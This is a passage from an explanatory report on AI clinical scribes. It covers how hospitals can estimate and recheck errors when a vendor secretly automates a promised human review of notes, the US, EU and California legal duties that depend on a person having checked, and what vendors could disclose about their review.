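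Interpreter errors are a good example of a blind spot in reviewing clinical notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two vendors' scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting what the patient said, one scribe carried over eight and the other all ten. When an error is carried over, an automated reviewer that compares the note with the interpreter's words will find that they match. A human reviewer who doesn't speak the patient's language has the same blind spot.

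A hospital needs to estimate b only if the vendor measured the reviewer's catch rate on errors unlike those its drafting software makes. If the vendor tested the reviewer on the software's real mistakes, and had people compare every note in the test with the recording, the measured miss rate already includes the blind spot. In the example above, that rate would be 37%. The vendor would get a misleadingly low 10% if it made up test errors that were easy for a language model to spot.

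Doctors can miss the same kinds of errors as the reviewer. The weaker automated reviewer in the first table leaves about 140 errors for doctors to catch. If most of these are plausible sentences that doctors also tend to accept, the doctors might catch 30% of them instead of 49%, leaving 98 errors instead of 72.

### What an average hides

Two vendors can let through the same number of errors a year and still pose quite different risks.

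Software may miss the same thing every time, whereas different people tend to miss different things. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 details (about 2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. Eight of these were wrong drug names. Three of the eight involved the blood pressure drug lercanidipine, and the other five involved products that combine two drugs. An automated reviewer that accepted such a mistake once would probably accept it for every patient on the same drug.

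For example, one vendor's reviewers let through about 60 serious errors every year. Another vendor's software has a 10% chance each year of developing a fault that puts the same serious error into 600 notes, and otherwise makes none. Both average 60 a year. But the second vendor's customer will probably see several perfect years first, and may reduce its own checks because of them. (A repeated error does have one advantage, which is that once somebody finds it, the hospital can search for all the others.)

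An automated reviewer can also get worse suddenly. Suppose a model update cuts its catch rate from 95% to 60%, and the vendor takes a month to notice. In a set of drafts like Zhou's, the errors left after the doctors' check would rise from 12 to 96. But if the reviewer worked normally for the other 11 months, the vendor could truthfully report a yearly average of 19, still slightly better than the transcriptionists' 21. A team of human reviewers can get worse too, but usually more gradually, as people leave or take on more work.

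Human reviewers also help to discover faults. A scribe who keeps correcting the same wrong drug name can tell the engineers. An automated reviewer won't report the problem unless the vendor has built a system to look for repeated corrections. In a hospital that receives 10,000 notes a month, a fault that affects one note in 1,000 will reach about five patients if somebody reports it within two weeks, and 60 if nobody does for six months.

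Finally, the hospital may put its own checks in the wrong place. Suppose it has one nurse to audit notes from two suppliers, and only the first supplier promises human review. The hospital expects about 0.2 clinically significant errors per note from the first supplier, as in Zhou's study, and 0.5 from the second. So it assigns the nurse to the second supplier's notes, where the nurse should find about 50 errors in every 100 notes. But if the first supplier doesn't review its notes and its raw drafts resemble Zhou's, 100 of its notes contain about 216 such errors.

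The hospital may also have filled the time it would need to recover. If it believes clinicians need only glance at their notes, it can book more appointments. In some of the online discussions that Atiku and colleagues studied, health workers predicted that employers would fill any time AI saved with extra work. The researchers recommend measuring how much checking remains before treating the time saved by automation as spare capacity. A hospital that measured this while relying on a false promise of human review would underestimate how much checking its clinicians need to do.

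### Re-examining the notes already delivered

A hospital that discovers a secret substitution also has to deal with the notes already in its charts. It re-examines them for errors that the missing or faulty check let through, a process called a look-back review.

The hospital should first make sure that the vendor keeps the recordings of patient visits. A radiologist can reread an old X-ray, and a pathologist can reexamine a stored tissue slide, because the original evidence still exists. Without the recording, a reviewer can compare a clinical note only with the rest of the chart. She might find an allergy that contradicts an earlier entry, but probably not a symptom that the patient mentioned once and the software left out.

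Michigan's unemployment agency went back over tens of thousands of its past fraud findings. A hospital may not be able to recheck all its notes quickly. At ten minutes a note, rechecking 120,000 notes would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. But a random sample can show within days roughly how bad the problem is.

#### From 3 errors in 600 notes to an estimate for 120,000

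Suppose the hospital picks 600 of the 120,000 notes at random, compares each with its recording, and finds a serious error in three. The error rate in the sample is 3 / 600 = 0.5%, so the best estimate for the whole set is 0.5% × 120,000 = 600 notes with serious errors.

With only three errors in the sample, chance strongly affects the estimated error rate. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval of 0.10% to 1.45%, or about 124 to 1,745 of the 120,000 notes. If the true rate were 0.10%, a sample of 600 would contain three or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.45%, the sample would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A sample four times as large with the same error rate would narrow the range to about 310 to 1,050 notes.

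The people doing the look-back will also miss errors. If they miss about 22% of them, as each of Zhou's annotators did when compared with the other, the best estimate rises from 600 to about 770.

A sample with no serious errors wouldn't rule out serious errors in the other notes. If k sampled notes have none, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Lijo uses this formula to work out how much checking a model needs before its users can stop checking. For a sample of 600 notes, the rate is about 0.5%, so up to about 600 of the 120,000 notes could still contain a serious error.

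#### Sampling by severity

A purely random sample consists mostly of notes from routine visits. The hospital can do better by first separating out the notes where an error would do the most harm, such as those recording that a patient started or stopped a dangerous drug. It should check notes that clinicians still rely on before notes about a treatment that has ended, because it may still be able to prevent harm from errors in the first group.

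Say that 6,000 of the 120,000 notes are high-risk, and the hospital samples 300 of these and 300 of the others. It finds serious errors in six of the high-risk notes, or 2%, and in one of the others, or 0.33%. It has to scale up each group separately:

- High-risk notes: 2% of 6,000 is about 120.
- Other notes: 0.33% of 114,000 is about 380.

The total is about 500 errors. Pooling the samples would give seven errors in 600 notes and a total of 1,400, which is far too high because the hospital deliberately looked where errors were common.

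Most of the uncertainty is in the ordinary notes, where the one error found in the sample is consistent with a total of about 10 to 2,100 errors. For the high-risk notes, the range is about 44 to 260. The hospital may therefore decide to reread all 6,000 high-risk notes, which would take about 1,000 hours, and to check a larger sample of the ordinary notes.

The hospital should also look at the kinds of errors it has found. If the software mistranscribed the name of a drug in one note, staff can search every chart for the same substitution, including charts outside the sample. They can't estimate the overall error rate from this search, but they may find more affected patients in an afternoon than in weeks of random sampling.

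#### Did the missing review cause the errors?

Some of these errors would have got past a human reviewer too. To estimate how many extra errors the substitution caused, the hospital needs a second sample of notes from a period when people did the review. Whoever rereads the notes shouldn't know which period each one comes from.

This comparison takes far more work than finding the errors. If the rate of notes with serious errors doubled from 0.25% to 0.5%, the hospital would need to reread about 9,400 notes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital that reread 600 notes from each period might find three errors in one and one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vendor could then correctly say that nobody had shown its automated reviewer to be worse. But the hospital would still have to correct the charts and tell the affected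 patients, whichever reviewer missed the errors.

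## Which legal duties depend on a person having looked, and who is liable if nobody did?

Some rules require a person to check software's work, and others excuse a hospital from a duty if a person has checked it. These rules mostly depend on whether someone actually checked, so a hospital can break them even if it honestly believed its vendor's claim that someone had. That belief matters more in lawsuits and fraud cases, which often depend on what the hospital knew or should have found out.

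### Messages to patients in California

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires these providers to include in each message a notice about the AI and instructions for reaching a person. The law doesn't cover appointment scheduling or billing, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). A message also doesn't need the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*, an unofficial copy of the code.

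Suppose a vendor drafts replies to patients' questions and promises that a nurse reads each one, so the hospital leaves out the notice. The exemption applies only if a provider read the message. If software did the reading instead, every one of those replies breaks the law, even if the hospital sincerely believed a nurse had read them.

The reviewer also needs the right licence. The law defines a health care provider as someone licensed or certified under California's professional code, so a medical scribe's review wouldn't qualify. A review by a nurse licensed only in another country probably wouldn't either. A hospital could therefore be in breach even when its vendor provides the human review it promised.

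The Medical Board of California (2024) noted that it and the state's osteopathic board have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law. Morgan Lewis explains that clinics and hospitals face separate enforcement under the state's health code. A regulator might be more lenient with a hospital deceived by its vendor, but there seems to be no published decision on this, or on how carefully a nurse must read a message to have "reviewed" it. The hospital can avoid both questions by putting the notice on every AI-drafted message, since the law doesn't forbid including it when it isn't required.

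### Translations of critical documents

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive US federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. Its regulations, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, let hospitals use machine translation but require a qualified human translator to review it when the text is critical to the patient's rights or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex or technical.

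The rule will often cover discharge instructions. If software leaves the word "once" untranslated in "take once a day", a Spanish speaker may read it as *once*, which means eleven. A second program might catch the mistake, but its check wouldn't satisfy the rule. Unlike California's law, the rule doesn't let the hospital substitute a notice for human review.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the regulations on gender identity, but the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain. HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination, which include language access.

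A hospital's good faith isn't a complete defence. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, explains that the rules prohibit unintentional as well as intentional discrimination. But when the department judges whether a hospital has taken reasonable steps, it considers how effective the hospital's written procedures are, so a hospital that tests its translation vendors has evidence to offer. Good faith helps more when a patient sues for money, because courts generally require the patient to prove intentional discrimination, though many accept deliberate indifference as proof. A hospital deceived by its vendor probably wasn't indifferent, but one that ignored repeated complaints about garbled leaflets may have been.

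The department has told hospitals that a translator should review critical documents "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. This suggests that a hospital could send out an urgent leaflet first and have a translator check it afterwards. But a hospital that thinks its vendor's translator has already checked the leaflet won't arrange that check.

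### When removing the reviewer creates a medical device

US law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that vendors explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because clinicians wouldn't have time for the review and automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

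A vendor's reviewer can't satisfy this condition on the clinician's behalf. If a hospital receives a recommendation marked "physician-reviewed" with no explanation of its basis, the treating doctor can't review that basis, even if the vendor's physician studied the recommendation carefully.

Removing the reviewer could also turn exempt software into a device. The exemption covers advice to health professionals, but the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. Software that drafts treatment advice for a nurse to revise might therefore be exempt. If the vendor removes the nurse, the advice goes straight to the patient and the exemption may no longer apply.

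Software that interprets medical images is a device even if a clinician reviews its output. The guidance describes a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against that program, but it would if the program also analysed the image. So a vendor that secretly replaces its radiologists with software may be supplying the output of an unauthorised device.

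This argument about secret substitution is an inference from the guidance and appears to be untested. The guidance isn't legally binding, although the exemption is in a statute. The FDA would mainly pursue the vendor, since most device duties fall on manufacturers. The hospital's ignorance wouldn't change whether the software is a device, but it would help to explain why it had used one without authorisation.

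### Europe's postponed oversight duties

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes helping them stay alert to automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a hospital relied on its vendor's staff for this oversight and the vendor had secretly automated their work, nobody would be overseeing the system.

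The EU postponed both duties in July 2026, so hospitals can't breach them yet. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some AI scribes may never fall under these rules. Atiku found that official documents treat software that summarises a consultation differently from software that only transcribes it, because a summary interprets what the patient said. A scribe that composes the note is therefore more likely to count as a medical device than one that only types up the conversation.

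For a large organisation, fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities setting the fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, so a deceived hospital could expect a smaller one. Nobody has tested whether a vendor's employees can provide the hospital's oversight. Europe's data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about people, and a court in Amsterdam has applied that restriction to Uber.

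### What the doctor and the hospital owe the patient

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the AI scribe leaves this out of her note. The vendor promised a human reviewer but didn't use one. The doctor signs it, and a month later a colleague reads the note and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. To win a negligence case, the patient must show that someone who owed her a duty of care acted unreasonably and that this caused her injury.

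The doctor who signed is probably the most exposed to liability. Medicare's rules for hospitals require the clinician responsible for a service to authenticate the entry in the record. Since September 2025, Texas has also required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates. The doctor can argue that she read quickly because the vendor had promised a careful check. This may help show that she acted reasonably, but it doesn't transfer her duty to the vendor. Atiku recommends that official guidance define a reasonable standard of verification and protect time for it. Without that guidance, lawyers for the patient and the doctor can dispute whether a thirty-second review was enough.

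Under settled law, a hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so it may have to pay for an employed doctor's negligence even if it chose the vendor carefully. The hospital may also have been negligent itself in choosing or supervising the vendor. Medicare's rules make a hospital's governing body responsible for contracted services and require it to ensure that they are safe and effective, so the vendor's assurance is not enough on its own. Relying on that assurance looks more reasonable if the hospital asked for evidence of the review and sampled the notes, and less reasonable if finished notes kept arriving after 40 seconds and nobody asked how.

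Causation may be the hardest part of a claim based on the missing review, because the patient usually has to show that a proper review would more likely than not have prevented her injury. She might cite Zhou's study, in which transcriptionists removed 91% of clinically significant errors, but her doctor's note had an omission, which is harder to catch. If the vendor's reviewers would have caught 40% of such omissions, a court could decide that the missing review probably made no difference to her. Every patient in her position could lose for the same reason, even though a working review would have protected 40% of them. Some US states award partial damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, but it isn't clear whether their courts would do so for a vendor's missing review. She would still have a claim against the doctor, whom she told about the penicillin herself.

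### Bills based on codes nobody checked

If a vendor promised that a human coder would check a hospital's billing codes and nobody did, some codes may be wrong and the hospital may have overcharged Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

A hospital that overcharges the government can owe much more if it did so "knowingly", which under the False Claims Act includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge. The government can then recover three times its loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. If 100 wrongly coded claims each brought in $50 too much, a hospital that made an honest mistake would owe $5,000. One that knew about the errors, or recklessly failed to find out, could owe $15,000 plus at least $1.4 million in penalties. The vendor can also be liable if it knowingly caused the false claims.

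Once a hospital discovers that the vendor automated the promised human review, it can no longer use the deception as a defense. It generally has 60 days to report and return an overpayment after identifying it, though it can pause the deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith. If it knowingly keeps the money past the deadline, it can be liable for a false claim even if the original billing error was an honest mistake. The obligation covers overpayments received in the past six years, so a hospital re-examining old notes for clinical errors should also check the related bills.

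A prosecutor might argue that a claim with the correct code was still false because the hospital had implied a human check that never happened. The argument looks weak, since Medicare doesn't generally require a person to assign codes, and the Supreme Court has held that a misrepresentation must be material to the government's decision to pay. It would be stronger where the payment is for a professional's own judgement, as with the unread images that led to Reddy's convictions.

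Insurers can have a similar problem when they buy medical reviews from outside companies. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. If an insurer paid a vendor for physicians' decisions but a program made them, the insurer would be breaking the law even if the denials were correct.

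### Patient records in an unapproved chatbot

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows a hospital to share patient records with a vendor under a contract that requires the vendor to protect them. The vendor needs a similar contract with any subcontractor that handles the records. A vendor that secretly replaces its reviewers with a language model may have such a contract with the model's supplier. If so, it has misled the hospital about the review but hasn't necessarily broken the privacy rules.

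If a reviewer pastes a draft note into her personal chatbot account, she makes an unauthorised disclosure even if the chatbot corrects the note perfectly, because no HIPAA contract covers the chatbot company. Under HIPAA, the disclosure is presumed to be a reportable breach unless the vendor or hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The vendor must tell the hospital within 60 days of discovering the breach, and the hospital normally has 60 days from learning of it to tell the patients. If nobody can establish which notes she pasted, the hospital may have to write to every patient whose notes she handled.

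A hospital that reasonably relies on its vendor is better protected under the privacy rules than under most of the others. The hospital needs a contract with the vendor but not with the vendor's subcontractors. It breaks the rules if it knows of a pattern of violations by the vendor and takes no reasonable steps to stop them. It can also be liable for the vendor's violations if the vendor is legally its agent, which depends largely on how much control the hospital has over the vendor's work. Closely directing the vendor's reviewers may therefore strengthen the hospital's defence against a patient's negligence claim but increase its liability for the vendor's privacy violations. The hospital has to notify patients of a breach whether or not it was at fault.

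### What the hospital told its insurer

A malpractice insurer may ask whether a qualified person checks AI-generated notes before they enter the record. If the hospital says yes based on its vendor's assurance, but the vendor has automated the check, the hospital has given its insurer a false statement.

The consequences of making a false statement to an insurer vary by jurisdiction. In California, an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively over a false statement that was material to the risk, even an innocent one. The hospital could then have to pay for a patient's injury itself. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can treat the policy as void and keep the premiums if the false statement was deliberate or reckless. If the customer made an honest mistake, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If it would have charged twice the premium,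 for example, it can pay only half of each claim.

The insurer would have to show that the hospital's answer about human review mattered. That might be hard if it charges the same price to similar hospitals that use unreviewed AI notes. No published ruling seems to address an insurance application that repeated a vendor's false promise of human review. A hospital can reduce the risk by writing "our vendor states that a person reviews every note", which is true even if the vendor's statement isn't. If the hospital learns that nobody reviewed the notes, it should correct its answer by renewal at the latest and check whether its policy requires it to report the discovery as a possible source of claims.

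### Recovering the loss from the vendor

The hospital can sue the vendor for breach of contract if the contract includes the promise of human review. Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist*, a law firm's guide to healthcare AI contracts, warns that most AI vendors explicitly refuse to guarantee accurate output. Such a vendor can still promise that a person will review every note. That promise may be easier to enforce than a guarantee of accuracy, because the hospital has to show only that nobody did the review, not that the notes contain errors. The hospital usually doesn't have to prove that the vendor was dishonest, either.

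If the promise was only in a sales brochure, the vendor may point to a clause that makes the written contract the entire agreement. The hospital could then claim misrepresentation. For fraud, it would generally have to prove that the vendor knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the hospital reasonably relied on it. Courts differ on when a contract can block such a claim, but they are more likely to reject the claim if the hospital expressly agreed that it hadn't relied on anything outside the contract.

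Even a hospital that wins may recover only part of its loss. Suppose it pays $5 a note for 120,000 notes a year, including $2 for human review. The missing reviews are worth $240,000. Rechecking all the notes would take 20,000 hours, as calculated earlier, and cost another $1.2 million at $60 an hour. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $600,000 of that $1.44 million, which doesn't include the cost of any patient lawsuits. Epstein Becker Green recommends basing the cap on the clinical risk instead of standard software terms.

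Many contracts also include an indemnity, in which the vendor agrees to cover certain losses. Indemnities often apply only to claims by outsiders, so the vendor might have to pay for a patient's lawsuit but not for the hospital's cost of rechecking the notes. If the vendor is a start-up, the hospital can recover only what the start-up and its insurer are able to pay.

Liability caps often don't apply to fraud, and many courts won't let a company limit its liability for its own deliberate fraud. The hospital therefore has a strong reason to find out whether the vendor knew that the promised human review was automated. But Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, points out that developers often hold the system logs a hospital would need to explain what happened.

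#### Texas and Pieces Technologies

A state can also act against a vendor for misleading its customers. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises and drafts clinical notes, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised that its software produced "critical" hallucinations less than 0.001% of the time and "severe" ones less than once in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company over allegations that these figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

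Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures, and no court ruled on the dispute. The company told HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerned only the hallucination rate and that Paxton's press release had misrepresented it. It also said the agreement was not a financial settlement.

A hospital could hardly have checked the severe hallucination rate of one in 100,000 itself. To support that rate with 95% confidence, it would have to examine about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to each summary, up to 54 in 5.4 million would have contained a severe hallucination.

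Pieces also promoted "board-certified clinician oversight" as one way it reduced hallucinations, according to Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements*. The state didn't allege that this oversight was missing, so the case is no precedent on false claims of human review. But under the settlement, which lasts five years unless the state agrees to end it early, Pieces may not make misleading or unsubstantiated statements about its testing or monitoring procedures. A false claim about clinician oversight would probably violate that term. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must also either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.

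The state relied on an ordinary consumer-protection law, the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. A hospital might not be able to use the same law, because the act excludes business customers with assets of $25 million or more. A hospital that large would have to rely on its contract or sue for misrepresentation, and hope that the attorney general also acted. Fierce Healthcare reported that Paxton also said hospitals must consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their staff accordingly, so hospitals shouldn't expect regulators to excuse them from checking what they buy.

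#### Enforcement over claims of human review

No US regulator appears to have brought a public case in 2025 or 2026 against a healthcare vendor for promising human review and secretly using software. But regulators have pursued the opposite deception. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering software eliminated the need for human order-takers, when people had to help with most orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

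The legal theory should apply whether a company exaggerates its automation or its human review, because either way it is lying about who does the work. A healthcare vendor has more reason to exaggerate its human review, since hospitals pay extra for people, while it is investors who pay extra for automation.

California has a more specific law, AB 489, in force since January 2026. It prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI from suggesting that the software's advice or reports come from a licensed health professional. A vendor that labels a chatbot's answer as a nurse's would seem to violate it. It is less clear whether the label "a nurse reviewed this answer" would, since that wording leaves open who or what wrote the answer. A hospital that passes the label on to patients is also deploying the AI, so it might be liable for the same false statement.

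## What should a vendor disclose about its review?

A hospital can't tell from the phrase "human in the loop" what kind of review a vendor does. Four vendors could all use it truthfully. At the first, a scribe listens to the whole recording and corrects every note. At the second, a supervisor reads one note in a hundred. At the third, an engineer reads the complaints that doctors send in. The fourth has no reviewers, and the human it means is the hospital's own doctor, who has to sign the note anyway.

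A vendor can also describe its quality control in some detail without promising that anyone reads a note before delivery. HealthDay (2026) reports that Abridge, whose scribe Kaiser Permanente uses, says it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after releasing a model. This lets the company learn from the errors doctors notice. But the number of edits also falls if doctors get busier and stop correcting their notes, so fewer edits don't necessarily mean the software has improved.

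### What the hospital needs to know

A vendor should say which notes a person reviews and what share of all notes they make up. If reviewers see 20% of the notes and correct 90% of the errors in them, they correct only 18% of all errors. The vendor should also say how it chooses the notes for review. If people see only the notes that the software rated as low confidence, they won't see errors in the notes it rated as high confidence.

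The hospital needs to know the reviewers' qualifications and who employs them. "Clinically trained" could describe a nurse or a medical scribe, but in California only the nurse's review would let a hospital omit the AI notice from a patient message. If the reviewers work for a subcontractor, the vendor should name it and explain how it checks the subcontractor's work, because a vendor that doesn't check may know little more about the review than the hospital does.

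The vendor should also say whether the reviewer has the recording, a transcript or only the draft. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found no common standard for how commercial scribes handle audio, transcripts and notes. The paper suggests keeping the audio briefly, for instance until the clinician has validated the transcript, and then deleting it. Deleting the audio as soon as the transcript is ready protects the patient's privacy, but the vendor's reviewer then can't check the transcript against the recording.

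The vendor should disclose the median review time and the share of reviews that took less than a minute or two, because an average can mislead. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of nine notes and 35.5 minutes on the tenth averages four minutes a note, but her median is 30 seconds. These figures can show that a review was too short, though they can't prove that a longer one was careful.

Reviewers may use AI tools themselves. A spelling checker is harmless, but a program that proposes corrections can cause automation bias. The vendor should list the tools it allows, say whether reviewers read the note before they see any suggestions, and explain how it enforces any ban on chatbots.

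Finally, the vendor should give its catch rate, with the date of the test, the number of errors in it and separate figures for serious errors and omissions. Misrai and colleagues want scribe vendors to report transcription errors separately by language and population, because speech recognition works less well for some speakers. Vendors should break down catch rates the same way, since an overall rate of 85% could combine 90% for most patients with 40% for the one in ten who speak through an interpreter.

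### A vague statement and a precise one

Here is an invented example of the usual kind of statement:

> Every note combines the speed of AI with expert human oversight.

The same vendor could have written this:

> A medical scribe checks each note before delivery, unless the note has waited four hours. In that case, we deliver it unchecked and mark it "no human check". This happened to 3% of notes last year. Most of our scribes are employees, and the rest work for Example Scribes Ltd in Manila. Scribes have the recording, the transcript and the draft. Half of the checks take more than seven minutes, and 4% take less than two. Scribes may use a drug dictionary and a spelling checker. We forbid chatbots and block them on work computers, but we can't rule out a scribe using her own phone. In March 2026 we planted 200 clinically significant errors in English-language notes without telling the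 scribes. They corrected 93 of 100 false statements and 71 of 100 omissions. We haven't tested other languages. We will give you 60 days' written notice before changing any of this.

A hospital can act on the second statement. It can tell its doctors to look mainly for omissions in a note, since the scribes miss 29% of them and only 7% of false statements. It can ask for a test in Spanish. It can also allow for chance, because with 100 planted omissions the true catch rate for omissions could be from about 61% to 79%.

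The precise statement also makes the vendor look worse. A hospital comparing it with a rival's "expert oversight" might choose the rival, which may have measured nothing. Hospitals can avoid penalising vendors for being candid by asking every bidder the same questions and assuming the worst when a bidder leaves one unanswered.

#### A precise statement from a clinical trial

Researchers sometimes describe their checks this carefully. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for a trial in Beijing with 86 patients who have had a narrowed heart artery reopened. Half of them can ask a chatbot about their drugs, diet and exercise.

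Trained researchers read the logs of all exchanges every day. Each week, two clinical experts independently review a random 20% of the answers for accuracy, completeness, safety and clarity, and a third, senior clinician settles disagreements. The chatbot uses one fixed version of its language model, and the system records which version produced each answer. The team will suspend the chatbot after a single critical error, such as advising a patient to stop taking antiplatelet drugs. It will also suspend the relevant part if more than 5% of answers in routine spot checks are inaccurate or inappropriate.

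This is detailed enough for a reader to see the limits of the review. The checks happen after the patient has received the answer, and according to the protocol, the system can't yet alert the clinical team in real time. A reader can also work out how likely the weekly sample is to catch a repeated mistake. If the chatbot makes the same mistake in three answers in a week, the experts have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of seeing at least one of them. If it makes the mistake in ten answers, the chance is about 89%.

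The protocol doesn't give the minutes spent per answer or the reviewers' catch rate. It requires close agreement between the two experts (a kappa of at least 0.80), but they could agree because both overlooked the same error. And since a protocol is a plan, it can't show that the researchers read every log. Reading every log is much easier with 43 users than with the 70,000 notes a week that Augmedix delivered. A large vendor might have to review a smaller share, but it could describe its review just as precisely.

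#### Trade secrets and cost

A hospital doesn't need to know how the model works, and it can sign a confidentiality agreement covering the other details if the vendor objects that they are trade secrets. A rival could learn something about the vendor's costs from its review times and staffing. The vendor also has a good reason not to reveal which errors it plants, because its reviewers could learn to look for them.

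The hospital should make sure the agreement lets it tell its own doctors the catch rate. According to HealthDay, the Veterans Health Administration study of AI scribes didn't name the vendors, for what its authors called "contractual reasons", so a hospital choosing between those products can't tell from the study which did best.

Cost is a weaker objection. If planting an error and checking what happened to it takes 15 minutes, a test with 200 errors takes 50 hours, or $3,000 at $60 an hour. The hospital in the earlier contract example paid $240,000 a year for human review. A vendor can also spread the cost of one test over several customers if their notes are similar.

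### A record for each note

Even a precise statement describes only what usually happens. It can't tell a doctor whether anyone checked the note in front of her, which matters if reviewers see only some notes or fall behind on busy days. For that, the vendor has to attach a record to each note, much as laboratories record which results their software released. It could be as short as this:

- Draft: scribe software, version 4.2, 10:40
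- Software check: version 1.7, passed, 10:41
- Human check: medical scribe 318, 10:52 to 10:59, recording opened, two corrections

The vendor's system should add the third line only when a reviewer has opened the note from her own account and returned it. If the vendor doesn't know who did the check, it should record "unknown". If the checking software later turns out to be faulty, the hospital can use these records to find the notes it needs to recheck.

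The vendor writes these records, so they have the same weakness as its other statements. They also won't expose a scribe who secretly pastes the draft into a chatbot. Still, a vendor can defend "expert human oversight" as loose marketing, but it would struggle to defend 120,000 entries that way if each named a scribe who never opened the note.

Canadian guidance already calls for something similar. According to Atiku, Ontario's privacy commissioner expects an AI scribe to flag text nobody has reviewed and to block its disclosure until someone verifies it. Manitoba tells clinicians to label AI notes "Generated by" followed by the system's name. Both measures concern the step between the software and the hospital's clinician. A note would carry Manitoba's label whether or not the vendor's human scribe had corrected it first.

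#### Would doctors act on it?

The record of the review belongs beside the button a doctor clicks to sign the note, because she probably won't open another page to see it. American regulators say that few clinicians used the "model cards" describing the AI tools in their record systems, even though the cards were meant to be a click away.

A model card describes the tool in general, so a doctor has little reason to open it twice, while a record for each note can give her new information. But if the signing screen shows "checked by a person" on nearly every note, she will soon stop noticing it. The experiments on second checkers suggest that the message could even do harm by making her read faster.

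A vendor would do better to show a warning only when nobody has checked the note, and keep the full record a click away. The warning should appear by default and disappear only when the system receives a record of a human check. A technical fault would then produce unnecessary warnings instead of false reassurance.

There seems to be no published trial of such a warning on AI-written notes. A hospital could run one by showing the warning on a random half of the unchecked notes and comparing how many errors doctors correct in each half.

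Doctors also need time to act on the warning. If a doctor signs 20 notes a day and spends an extra two and a half minutes on each unchecked one, she can make time for one unchecked note, but she needs another 50 minutes if all 20 are unchecked.

Atiku warns that calling AI text a "draft" may mostly make clinicians answer for the software's errors if they lack the time and support to check it. A "no human check" warning could have the same effect. If a doctor signs quickly because her next patient is waiting, the warning becomes evidence against her in a lawsuit. A hospital that turns the warning on should decide how much extra time doctors need to review an unchecked note and schedule that time.

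### What existing rules and standards ask

#### The US rule on model cards

In 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the US certification programme for electronic-record software, introduced a rule on AI tools that make predictions or recommendations. For the tools they supplied, developers of certified software had to show users a set of "source attributes" that together made up the model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these attributes, such as the tool's intended use and descriptions of its training and test data.

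ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) shows how much the rule left open. A developer had to describe how it monitored the tool's validity over time, but the rule set no minimum performance. Developers could mark several fields as unavailable, including the results of outside testing and of testing at the hospital. They also didn't have to fill in the card for another company's tool that a customer chose to use.

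The card had no field for whether the vendor's staff checked individual outputs before delivery. A vendor could therefore have completed it truthfully and later replaced all its reviewers with software without having to correct the card.

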